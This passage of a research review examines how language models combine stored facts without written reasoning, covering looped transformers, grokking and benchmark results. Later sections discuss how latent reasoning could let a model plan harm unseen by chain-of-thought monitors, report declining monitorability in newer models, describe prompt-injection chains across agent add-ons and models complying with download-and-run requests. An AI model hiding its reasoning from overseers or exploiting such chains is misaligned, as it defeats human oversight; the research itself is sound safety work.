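*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this explanation on bridge entities that the model already knew. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers correctly when asked for the person's country, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, it often names the head of state of their previous country.

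In the middle layers, where the model starts the second step, its internal representation of "that person's country" was no closer to Japan than before. Shi replaced only this representation with the one the model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on questions of this type from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the new fact, to about 55%, which shows that the model could already take the second step.

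Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the two representations together. On the test with fictional people and real bridge entities, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge entity. The training data contained no multi-hop questions. On another benchmark, three models answered 62 to 71% of questions about facts taught this way, but 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions about facts from their original training.

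The method could even improve the use of facts a model had already learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting the first of two such facts in a chain raised two-hop accuracy from 75% to 89%, although the rewriting added no information. However, the method needs a bridge entity that the model can already represent well, so it doesn't cover cases like Russ and Hay, where everything is new.

### People who never appear in a combined statement

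Fine-tuning is a small addition to a finished model, so facts learned in the original training might be easier to combine. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

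The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and an unexposed group, keeping each person's friends and enemies in the same group as that person. The training text included ordinary biographies of everyone, but only the exposed group appeared in combined statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. The models then practised answering questions about 75% of the exposed group and were tested on the other 25% and the unexposed group.

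Without combined statements in the training text, a model recalled 97% of single facts about unexposed people but correctly answered only 1% of two-hop questions about them. Adding combined statements in nine formats raised two-hop accuracy for the exposed test group to as much as 76% in a GPT-2 model and 78% in a Llama-style model. For unexposed people, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% in every format.

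The format of the combined statements mattered too. Statements that named the friend gave only 2% accuracy on their own, while ordinary sentences that left out the friend's name gave 54%, and the same information as structured database entries gave 71%. The test questions don't name the friend, and the models apparently needed practice at leaving the name out. Mixing the formats worked best.

The 76% probably overstates how well the model composes facts. Its training text included combined statements about the same people, so it may have memorized some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to the people rather than a general way of combining facts. On three-hop questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy, the models scored at chance for every person.

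The added statements also made the model forget some single facts about unexposed people. In the condition with the 76% result, it recalled 82% of the single facts about these people. If missing facts were the only problem, it should have answered roughly 67% of the two-hop questions (0.82 × 0.82), but it answered 1%.

The network's connectivity was not the obstacle. If friends and enemies were assigned at random, each person could reach about 80% of the group by following these links, since two outgoing links per person is well above the threshold of one.

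### Why the second fact is harder

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified which of the two facts causes the problem. They followed a design introduced in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The design uses an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts that link it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. The model learns every fact individually. It also trains on 273,600 two-hop questions, but these use only 95% of the facts, called practised facts here. The model sees the other 5%, the isolated facts, only on their own.

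The table shows how a standard model did on new two-hop questions, and how a model that reuses its layers did.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0 | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0 | 84% |

A standard model can therefore use an isolated fact as the first step in a chain of reasoning but not as the last. With 20 outgoing links per entity, three steps are enough to reach almost every entity from any other, so the model fails even though the network is far above its connectivity threshold.

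Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to different layers handling different steps. In their eight-layer model, the first five layers look up the bridge entity, and the last three use it to look up the answer. When the model learns an isolated fact, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, so the upper layers only have to pass the result on and never learn the fact. If a two-hop question needs that fact for its second step, the model has to look it up in the upper layers, which don't contain it.

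Two interventions support this explanation. Preventing the last three layers from using the earlier words of the question had little effect on accuracy for single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, the model got much better at two-hop questions ending in those facts, even though it had seen no two-hop examples with them.

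Wang and colleagues had similarly concluded that a standard transformer needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers before it can use that fact as a second step, and that training does not push it to copy an isolated fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found some support for this by comparing how much information models could store with the number of facts they had to learn. The results were consistent with models memorizing the relevant facts twice. Models used their capacity much more efficiently with chain of thought.

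Some tasks that need two facts don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even with isolated facts. Neither lookup depends on the result of the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. In a harder version, the training data never gave the ages of some entities and only compared their ages with those of other entities. The model worked out most of the missing ages during training, and it compared pairs of these entities with 99.3% accuracy without writing anything down.

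### Running the same layers again

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one remedy is to run the lower layers twice. The looped model in the table runs the same block of layers once to find the bridge entity and again to find the answer, so any fact available for the first step is also available for the second.

Looping also pushes the model towards a single way of representing each entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's representation midway through the model with its representation near the input. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one, where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction. Looping also helped with real facts from Wikidata, though less. A GPT-style model got 79% of questions right when only the second fact was isolated, and 66% when both were.

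*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a world of the same size. A standard eight-layer model never answered questions made of isolated facts. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran four times needed about 2,000.

Reusing layers doesn't always solve the whole problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that after the first loop, the bridge entity can often be read from a model's internal state, but in a form that the next loop can't use well. Replacing that form with the entity's normal input representation nearly closed the gap between practised and isolated facts, with no further training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) instead changes the training data, adding trivial examples that map a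 bridge entity to itself. Both remedies fit the idea that a model needs to represent the entity the same way whether it is an output or an input.

### A delay, and sometimes a jump

In the original experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had answered at most 9.2% of new questions about practised facts correctly. Its accuracy on these new questions approached 100% after around 50 times as many steps. On questions made of isolated facts, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

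This delayed improvement is an example of grokking. Wang and colleagues explain it by how much the model has to store. With 7.2 two-hop examples per fact, a model that memorizes everything has to store 8.2 items per fact, while a model that learns the general method needs at most two copies of each fact. Training mildly favors simpler solutions, so the model eventually switches to the general method.

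As the explanation predicts, more two-hop examples per fact shortened the delay. With 18 examples per fact, the model scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. Increasing the number of entities and facts while keeping this ratio fixed made no real difference. When the ability appeared therefore depended on how often the model practised combining facts, not on the number of facts or the density of links between them.

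A late rise in scores does not prove that a model has learned a general method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can improve late without reasoning through the bridge entity, and that this kind of reasoning can also be learned without a delay.

Kohli and colleagues saw a more abrupt change when they trained a looped model on longer and longer chains, in a smaller world of 200 entities and 2,000 facts. The model moved on to the next length only after it had mastered the previous one. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to master questions with up to four hops, but around 8,000 steps or fewer for each further hop, up to 19. At that rate, going from four hops to 19 took less than a tenth as many steps as getting to four.

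A test of ten-hop questions would have shown almost no ability for most of that training run, then a rapid rise. The network of facts stayed the same throughout, and three hops were already enough to reach nearly all of its entities. The researchers think the hard part was discovering the rule for combining facts, which the model could then apply repeatedly.

Even after training, a looped model could answer questions with more hops if it used more computation per question. One model had trained on questions of up to 12 hops, with its layers running eight times. When Kohli and colleagues let the layers run more times during the test, it could answer questions of up to 19 hops without new facts or further training. The gain was limited, because too many repetitions made the answers worse again.

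### Each extra hop needs far more practice

Standard models can also learn to follow longer chains, but they need a lot of training data to do so. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on profiles of 500 invented people. The people belonged to five levels, and each person below the top level had 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", to people one level up. The researchers included all the profiles in the training data and varied only the number of practice questions.

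| Hops | Largest number of practice questions that failed | Smallest number that worked | Share of all possible questions | Smallest number when easier questions came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | 20,000 | 50% | not needed |
| 3 | 100,000 (4.9% accuracy) | 200,000 (94.6%) | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 (6.3% accuracy) | 2,000,000 (100%) | 12.5% | 100,000 |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many practice questions. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Their results suggest this but don't establish it, because they cover only three hop counts. In a smaller world with half as many people and relations, the requirement grew by a factor of 5 for the first extra hop and 4 for the second.

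The cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in each chain. Twenty relations give 400 combinations for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 practice questions were enough.

Doubling the number of three-hop practice questions raised the model's accuracy from 4.9% to 94.6%, and doubling the number of four-hop questions raised it from 6.3% to 100%. A developer who tested only single facts and extrapolated from earlier four-hop scores would have had no reason to expect the jump to 100%. This is some kind of threshold, but the researchers tested no amounts in between, so they couldn't see its shape. It isn't a connectivity threshold in the network of facts, because the facts and their links were the same before and after the doubling.

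The threshold also depended on the order of the training examples. When the model trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2,000,000. Mixing the same easier questions into the training from the start helped much less. According to Yao and colleagues, the model first built a mechanism for short chains and then extended it. A better training order could therefore make a sudden improvement happen earlier without adding new facts.

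Inside the trained model, the bridge entities appeared one after another, with the first in the lowest layers and later ones higher up. This suggests that longer chains need more layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must be at least

k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of hops, p the precision in bits, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the model's pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For the smallest GPT-2 model at 16-bit precision, the formula requires only one layer per 1.2 million hops, so it has no practical force at this scale. The evidence that depth matters comes from the experiments.

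### Stored links and usable links

These results distinguish stored links from usable ones, a difference that tends to be lost when knowledge is described as a network of facts. A link is stored if the model can state the fact when asked, and usable if the model can also apply the fact in the middle of a chain. Tests of single facts measure only whether links are stored.

If a model stores c links per point and can use a share u of them, its usable network has a mean degree of u × c. A giant component of usable links forms only when u × c is greater than 1, even if the stored network is already well past its own threshold. The table applies this estimate to a large random graph with three stored links per point.

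| Share of stored links the model can use | Usable links per point | Share of points in the usable giant component | Share of pairs it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 67% | 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 3 | 94% | 88% |

A method that raised the usable share from 30% to 67% would turn a network with no giant component into one that connects most pairs of points, even though the model had learned no new facts. This assumes that usable links are spread at random and that the model can follow long paths. A standard transformer that can follow only two or three hops would gain much less. Looping makes more facts usable and allows more steps, so it could help with both limits.

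This source of suddenness differs from the one in the connectivity hypothesis. The model has already learned the facts, and a new architecture or reasoning method makes many of them usable at about the same time. Testing single facts wouldn't predict the change, because scores could be close to 100% before and after it. Counting the facts in the training data wouldn't predict it either.

Chain of thought is already a method of this kind. The models in the experiment with Russ and Hay went from chance to good accuracy by writing out the intermediate step. For systems that can reason in writing, looped layers may therefore add fewer new abilities than one would expect from the jump from zero to 97%. They could matter more for oversight, since people and monitoring software can read a written chain of thought but not a loop inside the model. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly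 for this reason. If models had to write down even simple reasoning, they would have more trouble planning something harmful unnoticed. The results were too mixed to justify relying on that, and current large models can combine some well-known facts without writing anything.

The gap between stored and usable links is also probably less clear-cut in large models than in the experiments with isolated facts, which used small models and invented worlds where each fact was either practised or completely isolated. In ordinary text, well-known entities appear in far more contexts than obscure ones, so usable links are likely to be concentrated around the well-known entities. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together could replace explicit practice.

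It is also unclear how easily developers could give this ability to a model they have already trained. *DiscoLoop* proposes testing whether further training can add loops to large existing models. If it can, a model that had passed its safety tests could become much better at combining facts it had already learned, without learning any new ones.

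## Combining well-known facts without writing out the steps

Language models get far more practice combining facts about the real world than facts about invented people like Russ and Hay, because their training data mentions things like Japan or the Nobel Prize in a huge number of contexts. Current models can combine some of these real facts without writing out the steps, and they are much better at it than the models of 2023. But real facts bring back a problem that invented ones avoid, which is that the model may have already learned the answer to the combined question.

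### Shortcuts past the bridge entity

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To combine the facts, the model has to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could skip the year, because so many documents mention both Johansson and the United States. It could also guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts like these.

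Yang and colleagues built a set of 7,232 questions that mostly prevents these shortcuts. Developers rarely publish their training text, so the researchers searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both single facts, and left out cases where it wrote down the bridge entity or could have guessed the answer without the starting point.

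Among the 41 models tested, success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models answered over 80% of questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. With chain of thought, scores were much higher and varied less between types of bridge.

So the mix of questions can determine what a benchmark seems to show. In this dataset, 6,975 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. An overall score would almost entirely reflect performance on the year questions, and a new version made up of country questions could move the same model from near-failure to success.

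### Lanthanum and Albert Camus

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a test in January 2026 that avoids shortcuts by combining facts nobody would normally combine. Each question starts from a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which a famous person died, and uses it to look up something unrelated. One question asks for the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate was born, where the laureate is the winner of the literature prize in the year (1900 + the atomic number of lanthanum). Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won the prize in 1957, and Camus was born on 7 November 1913, so the answer is 7. The question requires three hops and an easy addition.

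Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", because models have seen such phrases so often that the phrases work almost like names. The models had to begin their response with the answer.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
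| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Most of the bridge entities here are numbers, and many of the questions go through a year, the type of bridge that the 2024 models failed on. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but 60% on questions like these suggests a real improvement. It also shows that a large model can combine two facts without having seen those two combined before. In the experiments by Karmim and colleagues, small models could combine facts only about people who had appeared in combined statements during training. Camus and lanthanum have probably each appeared in many combined statements, but not with each other.

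Missing facts can't explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test of those facts alone. It also answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which got 31% on two-hop questions.

Performance may also depend on how well known the facts are. On a set of more familiar facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, and Greenblatt had only a tentative explanation for the difference.

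### Counting to 300

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include help from filler tokens, extra tokens with no useful content. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between each question and the model's answer. This raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% on two hops but only from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

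Filler helps because a model does some computation on every token it reads and can use the results when it answers. The extra tokens let it do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers, so it can't take more steps in sequence as the looped models in the last section could. The model also can't use filler to write down a bridge entity, because the tokens are fixed in advance.

Two-hop scores rose smoothly as Greenblatt added filler. The facts in the model did not change, so an evaluator who tested Gemini on three hops without filler would have underestimated its ability by about half.

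Gemini's scores may be inflated because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. To try to prevent it, Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's answer and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini might still have reasoned in text that the service didn't return, but Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit under 10%. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning, and a model that was writing out its steps would probably have done better than chance on four-hop questions.

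### A forecast that failed

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. To test this, Gao set up two questions on the prediction market Manifold. One was whether a model could by 2026 add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts.

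The harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (82). Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered correctly in 128 attempts. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong on both counts, but noted that Gemini needed worked examples in the prompt, which Gao probably hadn't meant to allow.

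One question about Euler is weak evidence of a general ability, so Greenblatt also wrote larger sets of both kinds of question. On sums of two facts, Gemini scored 89% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, Gemini scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7%. A model can look up the two numbers in a sum at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The same difference appeared in the experiments with small models, which could compare two people's ages but failed at chains. Gao's forecast therefore failed clearly for facts that a model can look up at the same time, and less clearly for facts that it has to look up in order.

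### Facts in the prompt instead of in memory

These tests require the model both to recall each fact and to join it to the next one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu removed the need for recall by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. The whole task is seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

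Only the largest transformers did noticeably better than guessing. They reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Transformers could find the statements but mostly couldn't combine them. Even with 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, they found a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time.

These were base models, which had been through only the first stage of training. Allen-Zhu thinks that larger ones may well learn the skill, but that a model just large enough for two hops would presumably still fail at three. If so, each additional hop would have its own threshold in model size.

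Large commercial models are far beyond this point. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop, so that it only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model was perfect on two and three hops and got more than 75% right on four. It was near chance on four hops when it had to answer from memory. So Opus 4.5 can follow a four-hop chain, but having to recall facts in the middle of one seems to stop it. In the last section's terms, the facts are stored but often not usable.

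### Same facts, different scores

How developers train a model after the base stage can change how well it combines facts, with little effect on which facts it knows. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to compare or order historical dates, such as those of the telephone and powered flight. They counted a question only if the model could give the same answer for each fact across several wordings and answer each sub-question on its own.

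Three of the models knew the facts about equally well, scoring 88 to 90%. On questions that needed two facts, the model trained by reinforcement learning on verified answers never failed, the one trained on human preferences failed 12% of the time, and the one trained to imitate written reasoning failed 47% of the time. Each failure rate is based on only 17 to 25 questions, and the models had different starting points, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

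A more controlled experiment started from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave it extra reinforcement learning on questions that combined several facts. The failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, depending on the training set-up, while recall of single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. A developer who tested only single-fact recall would have seen little change. The gain carried over only weakly to questions that combined a different number of facts from those in training.

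The number of facts a question combines is also a poor measure of its difficulty. With four facts, the best of the three models failed on 39% of questions about which event came next and on 93% of questions about ranking events. A curve of benchmark results against number of hops could therefore bend simply because the questions with more hops are of a different kind.

### A threshold or a steady climb?

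Greenblatt's two-hop scores rise from 9.7% to 31% to 60%, but three points aren't enough to tell whether the rise was steady. The models come from three companies that haven't published the models' sizes, and they also differ in training data and methods. Ordering the models by release date doesn't help either, because Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 but scored lower. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between latent and written two-hop reasoning on real facts might be narrowing as models grew, but they didn't claim to know the shape of the trend.

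A two-hop question requires the model to join facts once, and a three-hop question requires it to do so twice. If each join succeeded independently with the same probability, the three-hop score would be the square of the two-hop score. That would be 36% (0.60²) for Gemini with filler (measured 34%), 21% for Gemini without filler (measured 18%), and 10% for Opus 4 with filler (measured 7%). Failures compounding across joins are therefore enough to explain the three-hop scores.

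It also makes progress on three-hop questions look more sudden. From Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro, the two-hop score roughly doubled and the three-hop score rose almost fivefold. Someone who had followed only three-hop questions would have seen two models with very low scores and then one at 34%.

Compounding predicts that Gemini would answer 0.60³ = 22% of four-hop questions correctly, but it scored near chance. The model could be running out of layers for further look-ups, or the four-hop questions could happen to be harder. In either case, the result reflects a limit on how far the model can follow a chain and isn't evidence about whether its facts are connected.

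A test of this kind could hardly detect a connectivity threshold, because the threshold shows up over long distances and these questions span at most four links.

### GPT-6 Astra

The largest known improvement came later in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on every one of a selection of multi-hop questions without chain of thought. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The questions were chosen to bring out the difference between the two models, so the results don't measure either model's overall success rate.

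A broader measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the time horizon without chain of thought had doubled about once a year for six years, reaching just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

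The same researchers then tested Astra on the same tasks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take more than two years, and going from 3 to 40 would take almost four. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score. The researchers consider anything from 8 minutes to an hour plausible, and even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

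This looks like a break in the trend, at least across releases. Astra did much better on multi-hop look-up, as we would expect from a connectivity threshold. But it also did much better on puzzles, including the abstract visual ones in ARC-AGI, which depend very little on knowing facts. A general gain in sequential reasoning explains both improvements, including the one on puzzles that a newly connected network of facts doesn't explain.

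The cause could be a change in design. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer. If the rumours are true, Astra would be a large-scale example of the effect seen in the small experiments, where running the same layers again made stored facts usable without adding new ones. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' view that Astra also appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

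### Why written steps matter more for real tasks

Outside such tests, models can usually write out their steps, so scores with chain of thought are more relevant to what a model can do with its facts. Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly with chain of thought, but under a third of the two-hop questions without it. In *Composition Collapse*, chain of thought cut failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level. Once a model has written down a bridge entity, it can start the next look-up from the first layer again, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain.

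Latent hops can shorten a written chain, but unreliable ones make the model less likely to complete it. Suppose a task needs twelve facts in sequence. A model that writes out every step and gets each one right 99.7% of the time will complete the chain 96% of the time. A model that takes two hops per written step, at Gemini's 60% success rate, needs only six steps but will complete the chain about 5% of the time. As long as latent reasoning is this unreliable, a model will do better by writing out every step.

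Weak latent reasoning therefore also offers little protection against a dangerous capability. A model that fails every four-hop question when it must answer immediately may still follow a chain of forty facts if it can write out the steps. Weak latent reasoning does make those steps visible, because the model has to write them down. But the model might have to write less than Greenblatt's questions suggest, since the facts needed for a harmful plan would usually be much more closely associated than lanthanum and Camus.

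That visibility is declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), that the model's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

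## Combining add-on skills that are safe one by one

Nobody can list all the facts inside a language model, so nobody can count the ways they might combine. But some of an AI agent's abilities come from files outside the model that anyone can read. An agent skill, called an add-on here, is a package of instructions, often with code, that lets an agent do something new, such as search a calendar. The format dates from October 2025. By June 2026, one index listed over 1.9 million public skill files, according to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

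An agent can usually use all its installed add-ons in the same session and carry information from one to the next. The sites that distribute add-ons mostly scan each one separately, so a combination of two that both passed may never be tested.

### Checking 211,575 pairs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs among 1,520 add-ons from ClawHub, a public registry. They labelled each add-on with any of eight capabilities it seemed to have, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. For example, an agent that can both read files and send data could leak private documents, even though each capability is ordinary on its own.

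Of the 1,520 add-ons, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two add-ons together had every capability in at least one forbidden combination.

Most of these matches were false alarms. A program had assigned the labels by searching for typical words and code, so even the phrase "no API keys needed" could get an add-on labeled as handling passwords and keys. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed the matches, and a person made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, 18.2% of the matches were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%.

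That would be about 4% of all pairs, or 8,600, if pairs that match several combinations are as likely to be real risks as the rest. The estimate depends on a single reviewer, who saw the language models' assessments before deciding.

Although only 4% of pairs are risky, the number of risky pairs grows quickly as a user installs more add-ons. Five add-ons chosen at random from the 651 form 10 pairs, and on average 0.4 of them would be risky. Ten add-ons would have an average of 1.8 risky pairs, and twenty would have 7.7. Doubling the number of add-ons roughly quadruples the number of risky pairs, but they don't suddenly appear at any threshold.

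### Able to do it, and willing to do it

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would carry out a forbidden combination. They described pairs of add-ons that together could download a program and run it, then directly asked the model to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run a program in 36 of 39 trials, and only to download it in the other three. Sonnet 4.6 issued no such commands in 80 trials and Opus 4 issued none in 81, but only nine trials of each model were directly comparable with Haiku's because their trials covered a wider mix of requests and combinations. In a separate set of 81 trials, the three models were given only abstract descriptions of the capabilities and attempted the forbidden action 17 times.

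The add-ons probably had little effect on these results. In a control experiment, the researchers gave six other models the same request and changed only the add-ons. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The Claude models also had command-line access throughout, so they could download and run a program without any add-on. The trials therefore measured how willing a model was to obey a harmful request, and they provide little evidence about whether the risky pair gave it a new ability.

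Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, provide better evidence that combining add-ons can increase harm. They counted a trial as harmful only if the agent changed something in a simulated computer environment. One test paired an add-on that could only look things up with another that could act on what the agent found. The rate of harmful outcomes was close to zero with either add-on alone and 33.6% with both. In another test, the agent treated background findings from one add-on as permission to act, which raised the share of risky requests it approved from 15.7% to 27.0%.

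Li and colleagues studied attacks in which an outsider plants text where one add-on will read it, and the agent then carries that text to a more powerful add-on. Their program links two add-ons only if the agent can see the output of one, can control the input of the other, and the two use compatible kinds of data. Among 13,598 add-ons that had passed ClawHub's review, the program found 612 unsafe chains. In tests with the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of these chains worked, compared with 16.5% of combinations chosen by matching labels alone.

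The 13,598 add-ons form about 92 million pairs, so 612 chains is a far smaller share than Wang and colleagues' 4%. Li and colleagues kept only high-confidence chains, so 612 is not a full count. Still, the gap shows how much a network's density depends on what counts as a link. Better scans of single add-ons might also have helped, since only 13.7% of the chains consisted entirely of add-ons that another scanner rated safe.

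### Three ingredients at once

In an ordinary network, each link leads from one ability to another, so having the first is always enough to reach the second. Such a network can't directly represent a task that needs several abilities together. If abilities were linked only in this way, two safe sets of abilities would also be safe when combined. Any path to a forbidden ability would start from a single ability, and whichever set contained it would already have been unsafe.

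Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that this guarantee fails once a link can require several items. The proof uses three items, A, B and a forbidden F, and one rule, that A and B together give F. An agent with only A or only B can't reach F, but an agent with both can. Mathematicians call a link that joins more than two points a hyperedge, and a network of such links a hypergraph.

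In Spera's example, a travel agent needs three things to find the best price for a trip: the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. With only two of these it can't compare prices, so tests of single items and of pairs would both miss the ability.

The example has 12 abilities. An agent that starts with the ability to understand the traveller's request can also search for flights, search for hotels and check visa rules, but it can't get beyond those four abilities. An agent that starts with only the traveller's profile has one ability. An agent that starts with both gets all 12, because it can find the best price, which leads to the bookings, and the bookings lead to an itinerary, insurance and a package deal.

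The profile adds one ability to an agent that has nothing else, and eight to an agent that already understands requests. This example contradicts Spera's own theorem that such gains always shrink as an agent acquires more abilities. Sudden change is possible because the gains can grow.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several inputs together. The figure is only a rough guide to dangerous tasks, because these were ordinary ones and an automated rule identified the steps in the larger of the two collections.

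*When Safe Skills Collide* contains no case that needs three capabilities. Three of its ten forbidden combinations list three capabilities, but each includes a shorter forbidden combination, so removing these three combinations from the list wouldn't change the number of flagged pairs. A check of pairs would miss a harm that needed three separate add-ons. Checking every set of three among the 651 add-ons would mean checking about 46 million sets.

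### When the change really is a jump

The giant component of a random graph grows continuously, but rules with several ingredients can produce a jump. Moore, Istrate and colleagues analysed a large collection of items connected by random rules of this kind in *A Continuous-Discontinuous Second-Order Transition in the Satisfiability of Random Horn-SAT Formulas*.

Suppose that a share s of the items is available at the start, that an average of d rules can produce each item, and that each rule needs k ingredients. Let t be the share of items that can eventually be reached. The chance that all k ingredients of a rule are within reach is t^k. An item stays out of reach if it wasn't available at the start and none of its rules has all its ingredients, so

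1 − t = (1 − s) exp(−d t^k).

The smallest positive solution is the share of items within reach. If each rule needs one ingredient and almost nothing is available at the start, the equation becomes the one for the giant component. The table gives the solutions when an average of three rules can produce each item.

| Share available at the start | Within reach if rules need 1 ingredient | 2 ingredients | 3 ingredients |
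|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 6% | 5% |
| 9% | 95% | 15% | 9% |
| 10% | 95% | 93% | 10% |
| 27% | 96% | 95% | 38% |
| 28% | 96% | 95% | 94% |

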